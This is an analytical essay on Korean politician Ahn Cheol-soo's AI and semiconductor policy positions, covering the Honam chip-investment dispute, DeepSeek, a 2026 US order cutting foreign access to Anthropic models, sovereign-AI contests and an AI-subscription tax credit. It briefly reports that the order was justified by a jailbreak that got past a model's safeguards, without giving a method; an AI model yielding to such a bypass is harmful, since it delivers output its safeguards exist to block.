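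Politicians on Ahn's side also made big promises, so "unconditional investment" was not unique to Lee. Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the People Power Party, promised 200 trillion won, twice Lee's figure, with 150 trillion for infrastructure and 50 trillion for the wider AI industry. Kim Moon-soo promised a fund of 100 trillion won for AI start-ups and training for 200,000 young specialists. Ahn differed from Lee mainly over what the state should do, and he objected much more clearly to a public chatbot than to public spending.

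Ahn accused Lee of contradicting himself on AI chips. Lee had promised to support Korean neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips designed specially for AI, yet he opposed exempting chip developers from the 52-hour limit on the working week, an exemption Ahn considered essential. Longer hours might help engineers finish a design sooner, but the designers also lacked customers. The Asia Business Daily's *[To the New President] 100 Trillion Won for AI Investment?* reported that seven in ten Korean AI companies surveyed by a state-affiliated software institute had no plan or intention to use NPUs. Neither Lee's subsidy nor Ahn's exemption would support the software that connects these chips to applications, which Cho Hyungkeun of Moreh, a maker of software for AI computing, wanted the state to support before it supported making more chips.

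By late April Ahn was presenting the election as a choice between scientists and lawyers. He wrote on 25 April that Korea could no longer trust lawyers "who only look to the past", and that a candidate who merely read out speeches written by aides was an obstacle in an age of AI competition. As reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo Criticizes "Legal Professional Candidates" as Obstacles*, the criticism appears to be aimed at both Lee, a lawyer, and Han, a former prosecutor. Ahn also warned that earlier industrial revolutions had created jobs but the current one would take them away.

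The argument didn't win him the nomination. Ahn went out in the penultimate round, Kim became the candidate, and Lee won the presidency.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and Honam

The next dispute was about chips and involved much larger sums. In June 2026 Lee met the heads of large business groups one at a time, while Samsung Electronics was working on an investment in Honam, The Korea Times (2026) reported. Honam, the southwestern region around Gwangju, has little heavy industry and votes overwhelmingly for the Democratic Party. On 24 June Lee's policy chief said that talks on a chip cluster there were nearly finished.

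Two days later Ahn accused the president of abusing his authority. His Facebook post, which Jung (2026), in *Ahn Cheol-soo questions Lee's authority to direct Samsung, SK Hynix to invest*, reported in detail, made several arguments:

- Public projects that cost more than 100 billion won must pass a feasibility study, while the presidential office was demanding 400 trillion won for one region with no legal basis.
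- Local governments have to compete openly for state grants, but the president had picked Honam himself.
- In a free market, companies alone should decide where to invest.
- A court had once convicted a president merely for proposing that a conglomerate give money to a foundation.

The last point, which refers to Park Geun-hye, is too simple. Her case also involved bribery, and a friend of hers was behind the foundations. Samsung, by contrast, would own its factory in Gwangju and could profit from it. Under Korean criminal law, an official commits abuse of authority by misusing official power to make people do something they have no duty to do, or to stop them from exercising a right. Ahn would therefore need to show that the companies couldn't refuse. The missing feasibility study doesn't show this, because the study requirement exists to protect public money.

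Lee replied on 27 June. He wrote that the government had offered water, power, land, infrastructure and trained workers, that officials had persuaded and asked, and that the chief executives had then decided the investment would profit their companies. He called this administrative guidance, not abuse of authority or coercion (서, 2026, *李, 호남 반도체 논란에 "CEO가 이익 된다고 판단해 결단한 것"*). He added that people who had coerced companies in the past would naturally suspect others of doing the same.

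Lee's answer is close to Ahn's idea of a state that pushes the cart from behind. If Lee's answer is accurate, Ahn should have little to object to except the choice of region. But a company that depends on the government for permits, electricity and tax treatment will find it hard to refuse a president's request. Outsiders can't easily tell persuasion from pressure here, and neither man produced a record of what the president and the chairmen said.

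Lee's party announced on 27 June that it would file a criminal complaint against Ahn for defamation and spreading false information. Ahn replied that a complaint against Lee would be sent to the presidential office as soon as Lee announced the plan. *'호남 반도체' 두고 여야 정면 충돌…29일 발표 앞두고 공방 격화* (박, 2026) describes both complaints as threats.

On 28 June Ahn demanded that officials, Democratic Party lawmakers, local politicians and party staff immediately disclose what land they held in Honam and sell any suspicious holdings, according to Jung in *Ahn Cheol-soo calls for disclosure of land holdings tied to Honam region*. He said buyers were flooding the area around the expected Samsung site and every property on offer had reportedly disappeared. Ahn named nobody who had profited, but people who knew the site early could have made a great deal of money, and disclosure would be a small burden on honest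 officials. Lawmakers and senior officials already declare their property every year, so his proposal would mainly speed up disclosure and extend it to party staff.

Lee announced the plan on 29 June with the chairmen of Samsung and SK beside him. PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's two big memory-chip makers, would invest 800 trillion won ($518 billion) in the southwest. Each would build two plants. The whole programme, including AI data centres and robotics, came to 1,558 trillion won.

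Samsung's *Future Business・Management Plan* (2026), the notice it gave investors that afternoon, lists 400 trillion won for Gwangju and 1,650 trillion for Samsung's existing sites and Yongin, the main chip cluster south of Seoul. These figures fit Prime Minister Kim Min-seok's argument that the companies had found Yongin alone too small and wouldn't let pressure decide such a matter. But the notice gives no date for a board decision, so the 400 trillion won was an intention that Samsung's board could still change. The missing date doesn't prove coercion, because a company can announce a long-term plan before its board votes on each plant.

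The next day Lee told an audience in Gwangju that both chairmen had promised him they would build in Honam and Yongin at the same time, according to Financial News (2026). He had also appointed someone in his own office to oversee the projects. Both facts make the president look more involved than he suggested in his 27 June statement.

Lee's case for building chip plants in Honam rested on electricity. Many of the chipmakers' customers want suppliers to use only renewable power, the grid around Seoul is full, and the southwestern coast has the most sun and wind. The government estimated that the site would need 6.3 gigawatts, as much as four or five large nuclear reactors can produce, and 650,000 tonnes of water a day, enough for 2.1 million people. Ko Dong-jin, a People Power Party lawmaker and former president of Samsung Electronics, answered that chip plants need steady nuclear power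 and strong transmission lines more than nearby solar farms. Others in his party pointed to the region's severe drought in 2023. Responding to the charge that Lee had timed the plan for the Democratic Party's leadership contest, a party official quoted in the weekly 일요신문 (Ilyo Shinmun) said a government playing politics with such a project would have announced it before the local elections in June.

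On 1 July, Ahn extended the dispute to public money. He said a draft decree the government had published under the Special Act on Semiconductors could send up to 100 trillion won of unexpected tax revenue from the chip boom through a special account to Honam over three years, according to 이데일리's *안철수 "100조 반도체 초과세수, 호남에 다 써버릴 건가"* (2026). That figure is his estimate of the maximum. He asked the government to publish its funding plans and let the Assembly discuss them. This is his strongest demand in the dispute because it doesn't depend on what anyone said to Samsung's chairman. Lee had already promised to steer 20 trillion won of state support for the region towards chips, and the Assembly has good reason to ask what the rest will cost.

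Lawmakers were still fighting over the project when the Assembly began its annual audit of the government in October (안, 2026, *2036년, 호남에선 반도체가 만들어지고 있을까?*).

### Public money without public control

Ahn's own programmes, such as the 5-5-5 plan of 2021, need a lot of public money, which can seem inconsistent with his objections to Lee.

One answer is that the state can fund AI and chip development without owning or directing the companies. It can train engineers, fund laboratories and build power lines that any company may use, and let companies choose their own products and sites. Most of Ahn's positions fit this approach. He supports research and training, but objects to a state delivery app, a public share in a Korean Nvidia and the president choosing Gwangju as a site. His call for the Assembly to examine the Honam money also fits.

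The rule is weaker on ownership. If taxpayers bear part of the risk of a new industry, they can reasonably expect part of the profit, and a grant gives them none except through taxes. Taiwan took shares in TSMC and profited from them without keeping a large stake permanently. Ahn's arguments about dilution and Nvidia's enormous value apply to a permanent 30% stake, but not to a small early investment that the state later sells. Many public funds for start-ups work this way.

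Ahn is less consistent on whether the state should direct companies. His 2021 plan proposed government backing for displays and batteries, which would favour the few Korean companies that make them. Choosing a region goes further than choosing an industry, but it is the same kind of decision. His claim that investment must be left "entirely" to companies would rule out much of that plan. His complaint about Honam is more convincing as a demand for open rules and a vote on public spending.

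### One chief for science

By July 2026 Ahn thought the government was backing too few technologies. He told The Asia Business Daily that AI, quantum computing and energy, including small modular reactors, would change society most over the next five to ten years, but that government policy focused only on AI. The presidential office had a chief for AI, but Ahn wanted one for science and technology as a whole, with secretaries for AI, quantum computing and small reactors under that chief.

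The case for linking AI and energy is easy to follow, since data centres need a lot of steady power and somebody has to plan for both. The Honam dispute had just shown how quickly an argument about chips becomes one about electricity. Ahn's case for quantum computing was weaker, because he said it was connected to progress in AI and could affect the industry's future but didn't explain how.

A single chief might also settle funding disputes between the three fields. But the government already had a deputy prime minister for science, Bae Kyung-hoon, much as Ahn had proposed in 2021. The job of a new science chief in the presidential office would overlap with Bae's unless their duties were divided. The new post would also bring more of the country's technology policy under the president's direct control.

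## Foreign AI models, home-grown models and access to AI

AI models come mostly from American and Chinese companies, and Ahn's advice on how Korea should respond has changed a good deal since the start of 2025.

### The lesson of DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's latest. On 28 January Ahn called it shocking that a Chinese start-up had caught up so early. In a post quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo's Sharp Warning Amid China's Deep Tech Shock*, he wrote that the model had cost less than $6 million and that DeepSeek had made it open source. The $6 million covered only the final training run, not the research before it. Korea was still aiming for the top three in AI, but Ahn warned that the United States and China were already so far ahead that being third "may not hold much meaning".

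Ahn called on Korea to invest on a national scale as China did, find new technical approaches and build systems that allow them, and support AI start-ups. By his figures, China would put 1,800 trillion won into AI by 2030 and had 410,000 researchers, while Korea planned about 65 trillion won by 2027 and had 20,000 researchers. He also repeated his call for negative regulation.

The DeepSeek example doesn't support the first task very well. If a start-up using second-rate chips could match OpenAI for under 9 billion won, the size of the national budget mattered less than he suggested. The example supports the other two tasks better.

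The reported parts of the post don't mention the risk to users' data, which is odd for the founder of a security company. By 12 February, Korean government bodies and companies were blocking DeepSeek, according to The Korea Herald's *Security worries over AI* (2025). The app disappeared from Korean app stores on 15 February, and two days later the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, announced that downloads would stay suspended while it reviewed the app. According to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*, the regulator said the app "lacked transparency about third-party data transfers" and might collect too much personal information, but people could still use the website. Downloads resumed in late April.

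These measures dealt with the app, which sends what users type to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek had also published the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. A company can download them and run the model on its own machines without sending anything to China. Where a model runs also determines who can switch it off, which became the more urgent problem for Korea in June 2026.

### The American cut-off of June 2026

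The American company Anthropic announced two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 can find weaknesses in software at an expert level, and Fable 5 is a version for the general public with more safeguards. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *백악관 지시 5분 만에 글로벌 셧다운* (오, 2026). Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reported. The company probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

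This was legally an export-control directive from the Commerce Department that applied to one company's products. 이데일리 called it an executive order in its summary of Ahn's reaction, but executive orders are signed by the president.

The official reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a partner company had broken through Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive reportedly refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and thought a complete ban excessive. According to a Washington Post report cited in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, another reason was that American officials suspected a Korean telecom company on Anthropic's access list of having ties to China. 오 found this unconvincing because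 SK Telecom was the only telecom company in the programme, and its joint venture with China Unicom had ended long before.

Both models were still switched off on 17 June, when Anthropic's head of international business told reporters in Seoul that he expected a solution within days. The ban had ended by 1 September, when *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) described it as temporary.

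About ten days before the order, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the state's Korea Internet & Security Agency had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving vetted organisations access to Mythos. They wanted to find security flaws in their own systems before attackers did, but the order cut off their access before they could make much use of the model.

Ahn responded on 14 June, warning that if the United States blocked the use of AI while Korean industry still relied heavily on making chips, Korea could be reduced to a subcontractor for big technology companies. That would mean Korean factories supplying the parts while foreign firms owned the models and decided who could use them.

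Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, thinks the same chip industry gives Korea bargaining power. He told Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, that no advanced model can run without semiconductors, so Korea should use its strength in making them to become a trusted partner and keep its access. Both men could be right, since a subcontractor that nobody can replace has some power over its customer. But Korea's chip industry did not protect its access in June, when Samsung and SK Hynix were cut off along with everyone else.

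Ahn's warning was about industry. As one of the few lawmakers who have written an antivirus program, he was well placed to explain what Korea should do if attackers get models like Mythos before its defenders do. In a long interview on AI policy six weeks later, he mentioned his antivirus program, V3, only as a business success and did not discuss AI-driven hacking.

### Build a model or build on one?

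In his 28 July interview with The Asia Business Daily, Ahn argued against concentrating on sovereign AI. He thought Korea was too far behind the United States and China in talent and capital to compete with them in general-purpose models. Korea never had its own DOS or Windows, he said, but Korean developers used those systems to create the Hangul word processor, V3 and the web portals Naver and Daum. He argued that Korea should now do the same with open-source and foreign models, adding value in fields where it is already strong.

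He named manufacturing, healthcare and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. He also wants to digitise Korea's historical and cultural material and train AI on it. His example is the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*, a royal court record whose translation led to the film *The King and the Clown* and the television drama *Dae Jang Geum*. The project suits the kind of public spending he usually prefers, because any company could use the material.

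Ahn still wants to keep core AI knowledge in Korea, but he opposes putting "all national resources" into a race to develop Korean models. Eighteen months earlier, he had responded to the same gap with China by calling for investment on China's scale.

Ahn's precedents are more mixed than he suggests. Hangul and V3 fit his argument best, but they ran on DOS, and a copy of DOS kept working on its owner's computer whatever Microsoft or Washington decided. A hosted AI model runs on the supplier's machines, so the supplier can turn it off. Depending on a platform was risky even then. In 1998 Hangul's maker was close to bankruptcy and agreed to abandon the program in return for an investment from Microsoft, but a public campaign in Korea saved it. Naver hardly fits, because it built its own search engine and held off Google in Korea, which is closer to what the government now wants from a Korean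 AI model.

President Lee had made the government's case for sovereign AI on 20 June 2025, at a meeting with technology companies in Ulsan. He said that giving up on it because ChatGPT exists was like telling Koreans not to farm because Vietnam has plenty of rice (Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025)). The comparison works for security of supply, since a country that gives up farming can't quickly start again when its imports stop. It works less well for quality. Korean rice feeds people as well as Vietnamese rice does, but a Korean model much weaker than the best American one may be useless for the hardest tasks. Lee was also answering people who wanted no Korean model at all, which isn't Ahn's position.

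The cut-off a year later made Lee's argument look stronger. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that a country without its own AI would come to depend on others. The news agency Newsis (2026) reported similar efforts in the EU and Japan.

Korea's main effort to develop home-grown models is a competition that the government announced in June 2025. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. According to Kan and colleagues, the government gives the teams computing power, data and money for researchers, judges their models about every six months and drops the losers. Benchmark tests count for 40% of the score, expert reviews for 35% and user testing for 25%.

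NC AI came last in the first round. The government also disqualified Naver, whose model processed images and sound with parts of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It then added Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people that had raised $17 million. Motif spent about $15 million on computing to develop Motif 3, which Kan and colleagues rank as the best open-source model from outside China. On 18 August 2026 the government eliminated Motif, which had the best benchmark scores but came last with both the experts and the users.

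This result is awkward for Ahn and the government. Ahn says the gap in talent and capital makes competition unrealistic, but Motif, a tiny Korean company, beat the best open models from Nvidia and other American firms, though this does not extend to the best closed American models. The government had eliminated Motif from its contest even though it was the kind of company the government was looking for. Kan and colleagues think vague criteria such as "ecosystem impact" favoured large companies. Users also ranked Motif last, though they knew whose model they were testing. Ahn has complained for years about officials deciding the direction of technology, and this contest is a better example of that than the delivery app.

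His charge about "all national resources" is harder to defend. The competition's budget is about $350 million, while the data-centre programme that Korea announced in July comes to $919 billion, and its operators will probably sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Korean models may need some of those data centres, but the same buildings can run the applied AI that Ahn wants.

### What a second cut-off would do

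Suppose a shipyard in Ulsan wants a system that checks welds from photographs, the kind of applied AI Ahn has in mind. If the yard builds it on a hosted American model, an order like the one in June could stop the inspections the same day. But the US government can't switch off an open-weight model that the yard has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The yard could run one without sending its photographs to China, but it would still depend on a Chinese company to publish the next version. Licences are also getting stricter. A business that sells access to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs a separate agreement once it makes more than $20 million a year. The government disqualified Naver for using a few Chinese parts, so it is unlikely to accept an entire Chinese model in its defence systems.

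Ahn did not address this in the July interview, although he had warned about subcontracting only six weeks earlier. He recommended open-source and foreign models together, as if they carried the same risk, and did not mention the June order or the Chinese origin of the best open models.

He could have made a reasonable defence. The order covered two models that had been out for three days, so very few Korean products can have depended on them. The shipyard could design its system to work with several models and change supplier when it lost one. This would need some extra testing but would probably work for checking welds. Changing supplier would not be enough for the security agency, which wanted Mythos because it could do things that other models couldn't.

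A Korean open-weight model would fill much of the gap in his plan. It might be weaker than the American models, but Korean companies could build on it and no foreign government could withdraw it. Ahn wants to "secure foundational capabilities", which could include such a model. Lim, who wants Korea to bargain with its chips, also thought it would be extremely hard for the national project to replace the leading foreign models, and that the project should mainly strengthen the domestic industry. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much to spend, and Ahn has given no figure.

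### A tax credit for AI subscriptions

During the 2025 primary, Ahn warned that AI would take jobs. On 25 August 2026, he introduced a bill to give young people a tax credit on subscriptions to AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It would amend the Restriction of Special Taxation Act, which contains Korea's special tax breaks. *안철수 의원, '청년 생성형 AI 이용료 연간 30만원 세액공제' 법안 발의* (배, 2026) describes a benefit on fees of up to 300,000 won (about $200) a year. On that wording, 300,000 won is the limit on the fees a person can claim for, and the saving depends on the rate of the credit.

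A typical $20-a-month subscription costs about 360,000 won a year, of which 300,000 won would count toward the credit. If the credit refunded all of that, the user would save 300,000 won. At 15%, the usual rate for Korea's medical and education credits, the user would save 45,000 won.

She also has to owe enough tax. The lowest income tax rate is 6%, and a bill summarised in Bloomberg Tax's *South Korea Assembly Considers Bill to Partially Amend Income Tax Act* (2026) would keep it there. The table assumes the credit can only reduce the tax she owes, and it excludes other credits.

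| User | Taxable income | Tax at 6% | Saving with a full credit | Saving with a 15% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with no taxable income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part-time worker | 2 million won | 120,000 won | 120,000 won | 45,000 won |
| Junior office worker | 10 million won | 600,000 won | 300,000 won | 45,000 won |

To get the full 300,000 won, a user would need at least 5 million won of taxable income after deductions. Students and first-time job seekers would often get nothing, although they have the most to gain from practising with these tools. Even those who qualify would have to pay for the subscription first and wait for the tax saving. Ahn could fix much of this by making the credit refundable, so that the state pays out whatever exceeds the person's tax.

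Oh Se-hoon, the mayor of Seoul and a member of Ahn's party, tried a more direct method in July 2026, when he announced a plan to give 500,000 residents aged 19 to 29 a year's access to advanced AI services. The city could bargain for all of them at once, and Oh said it had got the price down to about $2.50, presumably per month. On 11 September the city council, where the Democratic Party has a majority, cut the plan's entire 5.6 billion won from the budget. It objected that the city hadn't finished the required consultation on new welfare programmes and couldn't justify the number of recipients. According to iNews24 (2026), the companies then told Oh they could no longer offer that price, and he could not promise that the programme would start in early 2027.

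On 13 July Bae announced that the national government would instead offer the whole population a free chatbot, built on Korean models and due before the end of 2026, according to the newspaper Electronic Times (2026). Ahn had mocked this idea when Lee promised it in 2025. Ahn's tax credit fits his general view better, because users choose a private service and the state only helps pay for it. It also costs less than the universal payment of 250,000 won that Lee wanted in February 2025, which Ahn called "premature populism", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheolsoo*.

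However, the three services named in reports of the bill are all American. Two months after warning that Korea might become a subcontractor to foreign technology firms, Ahn proposed using Korean tax revenue to help pay for their products. The proposal may still be right for a young worker who needs the best tool now, but it does nothing to reduce the dependence he had warned about.

### Professors, and a graduate school in Pangyo

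Ahn's plan for applied AI needs engineers as much as his critics' plan does. He said in the July interview that Korea used to attract people back after they had studied abroad, but now loses them. He wants looser rules so that university professors can also serve as company executives or start their own businesses. He had heard that a Seoul National University professor held an executive post at Samsung Electronics, the first such case, and he welcomed it.

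He has some experience of such a double role, since he taught at KAIST and Seoul National University while he was still AhnLab's chairman. The change would let companies top up academic salaries at no cost to the state, and students would learn from people who know what industry needs. But a professor with two jobs has less time to teach, and might steer students towards research that helps the company. Ahn did not discuss the rules universities would need on working hours and on who owns the results.

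The government offered each team in the model competition about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, and only Upstage took it. The other teams may have had their own reasons, but the low uptake suggests that Korea may have to offer more than recruitment money to bring people back.

On 24 July 2026 Ahn wrote on Facebook that the "Pangyo KAIST AI graduate school", which he said he had pushed for, was going out into the world with Nvidia, and cited a 420 billion won AI project between the two, 이데일리 reported. Pangyo is a technology district in Seongnam, the city he represents.

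NVIDIA did announce the partnership, but its announcement places the joint laboratory at the KAIST Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI "in Seoul" and doesn't mention Pangyo or Ahn. It includes a multi-year commitment to fund and train Korean researchers, but gives no total.

Ahn can't have been responsible for founding KAIST's AI graduate school as Seongnam's representative, because he visited it in January 2020, more than two years before he won the seat. He may have helped with plans to bring it to Pangyo, which would explain the name he used. He would deserve some local credit for that, but it wouldn't show that he had anything to do with Nvidia's decision. Lee also has a claim to the publicity, since he met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in San Francisco the same day.

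The laboratory's researchers will use Nvidia's open Nemotron models to develop AI agents for the Korean language and Korean industry. Ahn recommended a similar approach in the interview four days later, so the laboratory is better evidence for his policy than for his influence.
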